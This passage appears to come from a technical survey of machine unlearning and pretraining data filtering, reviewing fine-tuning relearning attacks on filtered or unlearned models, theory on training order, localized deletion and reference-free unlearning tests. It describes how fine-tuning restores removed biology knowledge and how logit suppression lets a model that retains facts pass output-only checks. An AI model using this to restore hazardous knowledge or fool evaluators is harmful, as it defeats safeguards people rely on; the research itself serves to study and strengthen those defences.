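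The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about these subjects, nearly 600 times as much as Roland and colleagues used for each subject, in about 10,000 steps. They ran this fine-tuning attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with low-rank adapters. The filtered models resisted it better than unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing post-hoc safeguards.

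The test somewhat favoured the filter. A language model had drawn up the filter's keyword list from the same collection of papers that the researchers used for the attack, so the filter was well matched to the knowledge that the fine-tuning tried to restore. If an attacker had text on a part of the subject that the keywords missed, the model would already have learned some of that part before the attack began.

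O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not improve, but circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. Recovery after training on unrelated text is better evidence of hidden knowledge than recovery after training on the topic itself. Fine-tuning on virology papers both teaches virology and revives whatever the model already knew, and the loss curve does not separate the two. WikiText can have taught little of the specialist biology in the questions, so most of what came back must already have been in the weights. The same test would suit a modular model after a module is deleted.

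Resistance to fine-tuning did not stop the filtered models from answering biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

### Relearning more slowly than the filtered model

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found that a model that trained on the forget set and then had it removed can relearn it more slowly than a model that never trained on it. The filtered model, which has served so far as the slow end of the scale, is therefore not always the slowest. They worked with image generators and removed classes of image, such as one digit from the MNIST set of handwritten digits or male faces from the CelebA set of celebrity portraits. Their method continues training on the retain set with an added penalty that pushes the gradients from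 the retain and forget sets towards being perpendicular, so that learning from one set should do little to restore the other.

On MNIST, the altered model regained the removed images more slowly than a model retrained without them, but on CelebA it regained them faster. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that their method truly removed the MNIST data but left the CelebA data encoded in the model. A method's good result on one data set is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

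*DETER* presents a training method designed to slow recovery. The method reserves no weights for the topic, medicine in these experiments, so there is no module to delete afterwards. The researchers removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model's predictions of medical text worse. They kept separate optimiser states for the two kinds of step, and both kinds could change every weight.

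They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical database, until it matched the PubMed loss of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. They searched for the learning rate that reached that loss with the least text.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
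| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression during training multiplied the fine-tuning needed to relearn the topic by about 20, while applying RMU to the finished filtered model raised it by only 50%. Suppression during training reduced general ability only slightly. Loss on general web text was 0.01 above the unfiltered model's, though performance on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell somewhat more than it did with filtering alone.

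The suppressed models were trained on medical documents, although only to predict them badly, while the filtered models were not trained on them at all. Both would pass a one-sided test, which requires a model to relearn at least as slowly as the filtered one, so passing does not establish that a topic is missing from the weights.

The factor of 20 also depends on how one measures recovery. Another model in the same comparison had medical text filtered out token by token. It reached the threshold for relearning the wording of PubMed papers with 0.23 million tokens, about a ninth of what the suppressed model needed. But by the end of a longer attack, the two models did equally well on medical questions.

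Something similar may explain why a filtered model with a billion parameters needed only 0.1 million tokens here, when the filtered Wikipedia models needed at least 85 million. The unfiltered model in *DETER* was trained on educational web pages, which probably included few texts in the style of a PubMed paper. A little fine-tuning teaches that style, and this alone may bring the filtered model's loss down to the unfiltered model's. On Wikipedia, the fine-tuning text and the original training text came from the same source, so the filtered models could not lower their loss by learning a new style. Token counts from different experiments are therefore not comparable, and even within one experiment a model can reach the threshold without learning much of the topic.

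O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they tried to improve on filtering by teaching false information. They had a language model rewrite papers on biological threats to include errors, then added these to the final phase of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the true facts under fine-tuning, but their scores on the biology questions before any attack often rose. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the style of the questions, even from false biology, to guess better.

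### What recovery speed does not reveal

Relearning tests rest on the assumption that a model recovers slowly because it lacks information. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Many different sets of weights can produce identical outputs on every input. Two such sets contain the same information, but their gradients differ, so fine-tuning can change one much faster than the other. Therefore, no measure of information alone can guarantee slow recovery.

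They tested the argument on the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They changed only how each model's weights represented its function, and could make the filtered model recover nearly as fast as the unfiltered one, or the unfiltered model recover more slowly than the filtered one. They suggest that, after accounting for this effect, filtering may do little to slow an attacker. But their runs were far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks, and they limit their conclusion about these models to the runs and budget they tested.

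Rosati and colleagues also use a model with a single weight to show that the order of training matters. The weight starts at zero, trains once towards a secret label of either +1 or −1, and then trains repeatedly towards zero on harmless examples. With a step size of 0.1, the secret example moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1, and each harmless step shrinks it by a tenth. After 20 harmless steps, the weight is about 0.012 from zero, and anyone who reads it can still tell the label from its sign. But if the label was +1, fine-tuning the weight halfway to +1 takes seven steps, the same number as for a model that never saw the secret example.

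In a small language model, recovery tended to take longer when the topic text came earlier in training. Modular methods differ in when and how much they expose the core to topic text, so cores from two methods could recover at different speeds even if they retain the same amount of a topic.

Fast recovery does not prove hidden knowledge either, since the filtered model could be made to learn the topic quickly without any new training data, though this took a deliberate change to its weights. Lee and colleagues compared models of the same design that had not been altered this way, so leftover knowledge remains the best explanation of their result. The comparison is less reliable for a GRAM or SGTM core, which was trained alongside modules and may respond differently to fine-tuning for that reason alone.

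An additional control could help separate the effect of leftover virology knowledge from a general difference in how the models respond to training. Researchers could fine-tune the modular model after deletion and the filtered model on virology, then fine-tune fresh copies of both on a subject absent from their training data, such as a new language. If the modular model relearns virology faster than the filtered model but learns the language at the same speed, leftover virology knowledge is the likely cause. If it is faster or slower at both, the cause is probably how its weights respond to training in general. Training several filtered models with different seeds would show how much recovery curves vary among models whose original training data contained no virology.

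## Deleting knowledge from a model already trained

Most existing models have no module for virology, so removing the subject means changing weights that the model also uses for other things. One approach fine-tunes the whole model to suppress the topic. Another finds the weights that matter most to the topic and changes only those. Both are forms of post-hoc unlearning. MaxEnt and RMU are too, and fine-tuning largely reversed their effects in the relearning tests.

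### Why the order of training matters

Yu and colleagues argue that the post-hoc methods they call "local" cannot in general reproduce the filtered model. These methods use only gradients computed on the forget set, so the compute they need does not grow with the size of the retain set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which takes ordinary training steps on the forget set but in the direction that raises the loss.

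The argument concerns two models trained on the same data in different orders. Large models usually train in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety examples, and the final weights depend on the order of these stages. A local method does not take that order into account. If the method moves the two models further apart, they cannot both end up close to the same filtered model.

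The proof uses linear regression with more weights than training examples. The model's prediction for an input x is x·θ, and each training stage minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ·‖θ − θ_prev‖²,

where X holds the stage's inputs, y holds the targets, and θ_prev is the set of weights from the previous stage. The second term keeps the new weights near the old ones, so an earlier stage leaves a trace. One model trains on data set A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A. Both start from zero, and with continuous random data they end with different weights with probability one.

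Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same k forget examples, with inputs X_U and targets y_U. With step size η, each step is

θ ← θ + (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ(X_U·θ − y_U).

Subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels y_U. If Δ is the difference between the two sets of weights, I is the identity matrix and M = (2η/k)·X_UᵀX_U, each step multiplies Δ by I + M. After t steps,

Δₜ = (I + M)^t · Δ₀.

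The difference grows in the directions that the forget inputs span and stays constant in all others. Yu and colleagues prove that Δ₀ almost always has a component in the growing directions and that a random test set of at least k inputs will reveal it. They measure the result with d, the mean squared distance between two models' predictions. From some step onwards,

d ≥ C · (1 + ρ)^(2t),

where ρ is an average growth rate per step, and C is a positive constant that depends on the initial difference and the test inputs.

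Suppose two models start with a squared distance of 0.0001, and their whole difference lies along a direction in which it grows by 10 percent a step. After 50 steps the difference is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as large, so the squared distance is about 13,800 times as large, or 1.38. Now suppose a model counts as equivalent to the filtered one if the squared distance between them is at most 0.01. Two models that both pass are each within 0.1 of the filtered model, so they are at most 0.2 apart, which is a squared distance of 0.04. The pair exceeds 0.04 at step 32, and from then on at least one of them fails, whatever the filtered model predicts.

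The theorem adds little over many steps, because gradient ascent is already unstable. On a squared loss, it makes each model's own predictions diverge without limit, so even a single model with one training history eventually fails. Developers avoid this by stopping early, so the practical question is whether training order affects the result within the first few steps. Yu and colleagues tested this on language models.

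### One forget set in four positions

The researchers fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages. The stages taught instruction following, facts about the invented authors in TOFU, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. Their stage came first, second, third or last, depending on the run, while the other three stages kept the same order.

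The researchers then unlearned the refusals for one pass over the data, using gradient ascent or one of two related methods, NPO and SimNPO. Their forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the standard refusal and 20 similar phrases. These are the results for gradient ascent on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Position of the refusals | Forget score | Change in log-likelihood of TOFU answers |
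|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.50 |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.15 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.07 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.67 |

(The last column shows the size of the change, worked out from a published score equal to one minus it. The TOFU answers were meant to stay, so a smaller change is better.)

The same method with the same settings thus produced forget scores that varied fivefold, depending only on when the model had learned the refusals. Stopping at a different time for each training history would not remove this difference, because the models were not at different points on the same path. The model that learned the refusals third forgot less than the one that learned them first, yet its answers about the authors changed more.

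Unlearning was slowest when it immediately followed the stage being unlearned, which Yu and colleagues call a recency effect. In their published scores, this happened in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the stages.

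The order also affected what the models forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two wordings of a compliant answer and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts. They tried all six orders of teaching these responses, then had the model unlearn one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became much less likely, so the model could still give the other. Both wordings became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the target wording first.

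Most of these results come from a single run. Yu and colleagues repeated one experiment on the smallest Qwen model with four seeds, and the intervals were narrow for the first few steps but widened later. They did not train a filtered language model, so the experiments show that the four models cannot all match one reference closely, but not how far each is from it.

### Would a separate reference for each order help?

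A developer who retrained without the forget set would presumably keep the remaining stages in their original order. Each training history would then have its own filtered model as the target, so two unlearned models with different histories could differ even if both matched their targets.

In the linear model, giving each unlearned model its own reference only postpones the failure, because the references stay fixed while the unlearned models keep separating. If the two references' predictions have a root-mean-square distance of 0.05, the unlearned models in the earlier example could be 0.25 apart instead of 0.2 while each stayed within tolerance of its own reference. They would exceed that limit at step 34 instead of step 32.

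The objection does not apply to the four-stage experiment. The refusals made up an entire stage, and removing it leaves the same three stages in the same order in all four cases. The optimiser and learning-rate schedule restarted at each stage, so the retraining procedure would also be identical. All four models therefore had the same filtered model as their target, apart from seed noise. Separate references would matter if the forget set were only part of a stage, such as the virology papers in a larger scientific corpus.

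Yu and colleagues conclude that a method cannot always match retraining if it uses only forget-set gradients and ignores the training history. Their result does not rule out methods that also use retain data, though Yu and colleagues expect the amount needed to grow as the data becomes more varied. The theorem does not apply to deleting a module, because deletion takes no gradient steps and so cannot amplify a difference between two training histories.

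### Searching for the right weights

If a topic occupied a small part of an ordinary model, finding that part after training could provide a module to delete. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of this kind for image classifiers, called Deletion by Example Localization (DEL). DEL scores each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient on the forget set and taking the absolute value. It then ranks channels, groups of weights that each compute one feature, by the average score of their most important weights. Finally, it resets the highest-ranked channels and fine-tunes them on the retain set.

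In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the forget set was 10 percent of the training images, all from two classes. After DEL reset 30 percent of the weights, the model's accuracy on the forget set was 0.4 points below the retrained model's, with an error of about 1 point, and its accuracy on test images was 2.2 points lower.

The choice of channels mattered. When Torkzadehmahani and colleagues reset about 16 percent of the weights, accuracy on the forget set was 2.9 points higher than after retraining. The gap was 8.6 points when they picked the same number of channels in each layer at random. Still, resetting and retraining almost a third of a network is very different from deleting a small module.

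Changing a set of weights can also remove a behaviour that training stored in other weights. To test whether a method finds the right weights, researchers need a model in which they already know where training stored the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made such models using gradient masks like those of gradient routing and SGTM. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on general text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people.

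They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the maskable weights. Text about a group updated only that group's weights, while general text updated the whole model. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the details to be forgotten were trained into 15 percent of the maskable weights.

Boglioni and colleagues then applied three methods that had no access to the masks. SimNPO may change any weight, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex restrict their changes to parts of the model chosen as relevant. A fourth method, OracleGrad, used the true mask for the forget set and could change only the weights within it. It combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

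Each method's score is the probability that a random weight inside the mask showed more sign of unlearning than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest of the three methods that did not use the mask, at 0.515. OracleGrad scored 0.915, as expected, because the mask confined its changes. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses nearly as well as OracleGrad, so there was almost no sign in its outputs that it had missed the weights through which the model learned them.

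The researchers then fine-tuned the altered models on other people's personal details and asked them up to 200 times about each of the 100 people they were meant to forget. Models altered with OracleGrad revealed the fewest email addresses, those altered with SimNPO revealed some, and those altered with AlphaEdit or MemFlex revealed many. For numerical details, though, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, and the larger model altered with MemFlex revealed no phone numbers. Changing the right weights therefore seems to help against this attack, but some methods resisted it without doing so.

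Single weights scattered at random across a network are probably harder to find than a compact module. They may also be harder to find than knowledge in an ordinary model, so a low score here does not prove that every search would fail on such a model. Knowing the mask would not make exact deletion possible, because general text had also updated the masked weights, and setting them to zero would remove more than the personal details. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store a memory in any one place, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights or modules during training.

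### Comparison with a matched reference

The masks show where a method changed the model, but measuring whether the result matches filtering requires a retrained model with the same history. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) reduced the compute needed for this by adding a little knowledge to existing models and retraining only that last stage. They used nine open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and five seeds for each, making 45 cases.

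In each case, the researchers taught the model four invented facts to forget and four to keep, mixed with text from Wikipedia. To build the reference model, they started from the same base model and replayed the same training stream without the facts to forget. Without the facts to keep, restoring the base model would be an easy and perfect way to remove the facts to forget.

They also measured seed noise by retraining the reference three times in one case from each of five model families. In the middle family, 90% of the differences in loss on individual facts were below 0.93. A difference of 0.93 means that one retrained model gives an answer about 2.5 times the probability that another does. In the noisiest family, 90% were below 2.92, which corresponds to a factor of about 19.

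Yang and Yeung then produced 820 altered models using five unlearning methods at various settings. A common test compares such a model's predictions with the reference model's on the wordings used in training. On new paraphrases of the facts targeted for removal, models that passed this test still had a loss 2.82 below the level for facts never learned, so they gave the right answers roughly 17 times the probability expected without that knowledge.

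Methods that trained against particular wordings, including gradient ascent and NPO, suppressed little beyond those wordings. The two methods that edited the weights directly generalised better. One switches off selected weights in the feed-forward layers, and the other subtracts the weight changes that training on the forget set alone would cause. But both damaged facts the model was supposed to keep.

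A stricter test required each altered model to be within seed noise of the reference on new paraphrases, and set similar limits on damage to the retained facts and on lasting side effects. Only 38 of the 820 models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. The noisiest family accounted for 29 of the 38 passing models, because its tolerance was the widest. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance to every family, 4 models passed.

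Post-hoc methods can therefore come close to the results of retraining when the target is a handful of recently added facts, but they seldom do. Identifying the successes also required a retrained reference model, which unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. A subject such as virology is likely to be harder to remove because the model learns it throughout training and it is connected with many other subjects.

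Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared internal representations as well as outputs. They removed one class from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and trained ten models without that class, plus an eleventh as a control. They measured CKA, the similarity of internal activations, in the last layer before the output. Pairs of retrained models typically scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on images of the removed class. The table gives results for the control, the original model and five of the seven methods tested:

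| Model | Accuracy on removed class | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained models on removed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained control | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| Original model | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.63 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.63 |

All five methods look much like retraining when accuracy is the only measure. But the CKA scores for these five methods and the other two fell clearly outside the range for retrained models, while the control's fell inside it. This difference alone doesn't prove that the altered models still held knowledge of the removed class.

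Yong and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on five images of the removed class and counted the epochs until accuracy on that class reached 90 percent. Seven of the ten retrained models reached that level, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs, and POUR-D reached it in two of three runs, after 15 or 16 epochs. SCRUB took only 4 or 5, but by then it had lost all accuracy on the other classes, so its speed is hard to interpret.

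Amnesiac never recovered the removed class within the time allowed, although its CKA score was by far the lowest in the table. A low score can therefore mean either that a method scrambled a class's representation or that it left the old one in place. CKA can show that a model differs from retrained ones, but not whether the removed class is easy to restore.

### When nobody can afford a filtered model

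Developers of the largest models usually cannot train a filtered model just to check an unlearning method, and if they could, they might as well release that model instead of the unlearned one. Some researchers have therefore looked for tests that don't need a filtered model for comparison. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for groups of training examples. The idea is that training a model on examples together leaves its activations for them statistically related in a way that its activations for new examples are not.

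The test splits a group at random into two halves of n examples and computes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion,

HSIC = Tr(K·H·L·H) / (n − 1)².

K is a table of how similar the model's activations are for each pair of examples in the first half, and L is the same table for the second half. H subtracts averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The researchers repeat the calculation for 200 random pairings of the two halves, and do the same for a group known to be in the training data and a group known to be outside it. Unlearning passes the test if the forget group's values are distributed more like the outside group's than the training group's.

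Zhang and colleagues checked the test on retrained image classifiers, where they knew which examples had been in the training data. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the test's F1 score, a measure of correct classification for which 1 is perfect, was between 0.97 and 1.00 in every setting. For a simpler network on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the data removed, it was 0.45 with groups of 400 images and 0.79 with groups of 2,000. The test can therefore be unreliable for some models unless the groups are large.

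A pass shows only that the forget group looks more like new data than like training data. It doesn't limit how far the model can be from one trained on filtered data. It is also unclear what the score measures, because the examples in the two halves have no natural pairing. Averaged over all pairings, the formula depends only on how similar the activations are within each half. The test may therefore detect that a model spreads its training examples further apart, and unlearning could change that spread without removing what the model had learned.

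The method is also designed for forget sets drawn at random from the training data. Virology papers differ from general text whether or not the model trained on them, so a fair test would need other virology papers that are known to be in the training data and are not being removed. A developer removing the whole subject has no such papers.

Yang and Yeung devised a reference-free test for individual facts. They invented further facts of the same kind that no model was trained on. For each fact the model was meant to forget and each new one, they calculated how much the altered model's loss differed from the base model's. If the differences rank significantly lower for the facts it was meant to forget, the altered model evidently retains some information about them and fails the test.

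The number of new facts limits what such a test can detect. With m forgotten facts and n new ones, the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four of each, there are 70 ways, so the smallest p-value is 0.014. But when the researchers tested 20 altered models together, the correction for multiple tests required a p-value of at most 0.0025 (0.05/20) for the first rejection, so the test could not have rejected any of them, however much forgotten knowledge they retained. With four forgotten facts and 16 new ones, there are 4,845 ways, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models.

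In a separate check on models already known to have learned the facts or not, the test rejected the model that had learned them in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. This is good evidence that the test detects knowledge nobody has tried to hide. But only 28 percent of the 322 altered models that passed were statistically equivalent, within a margin of 0.93, to a model that had never learned the facts.

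Deliberate concealment defeats the test more easily. Yang and Yeung took the model that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers, leaving its weights unchanged. The altered model passed in 28 of the 45 cases. In 12 of those, it also passed the further checks that require only running the model, including a comparison of its loss with the reference's. Fine-tuning would expose the concealment, but a developer who tests only the model's outputs has to trust whoever altered it.

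Fixed pass marks set without a reference can also be too strict. Yang and Yeung initially required a loss of at most 0.5 on the retained facts and a similarly small lasting change after relearning the forgotten ones. The retrained reference met all the requirements in only one of 45 cases. Even the original model, which had learned the retained facts and undergone no removal, met the loss limit on those facts in only four.

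The most basic difficulty is that a filtered model may be able to infer some of what was removed. On TOFU, the retrained model's loss on the forgotten answers was only about 0.5 to 2, apparently because it had learned the style of the answers from the data on the remaining authors. The loss was about 8 on comparable questions that no model had trained on. A test that used those questions as its baseline rejected all 16 altered models in each of three runs, because they seemed to remember too much.

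Yang and Yeung prove, under strong assumptions, that a method of this kind can reliably pick an adequate model only if the tester can work out the reference model's loss on the forget set from what they observe. For unrelated invented facts, other invented facts provide a good estimate. They would not provide one for virology, because a filtered model can predict part of it from general biology. The test also needs a base model from before the knowledge was added, which doesn't exist for a subject learned throughout the original training.

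They did find a way to recognise such cases without a reference. They put supporting evidence for a fact in the base model's prompt and measured how much higher its loss still was than the loss of the model that had learned the fact. In a controlled experiment, this gap closely tracked the true difference between the retrained model and the one that had learned the facts (rank correlation 0.97). A developer can take a small gap as a sign that the retain set may already give the facts away, but the gap did not help predict which of the altered models was closest to the retrained one.
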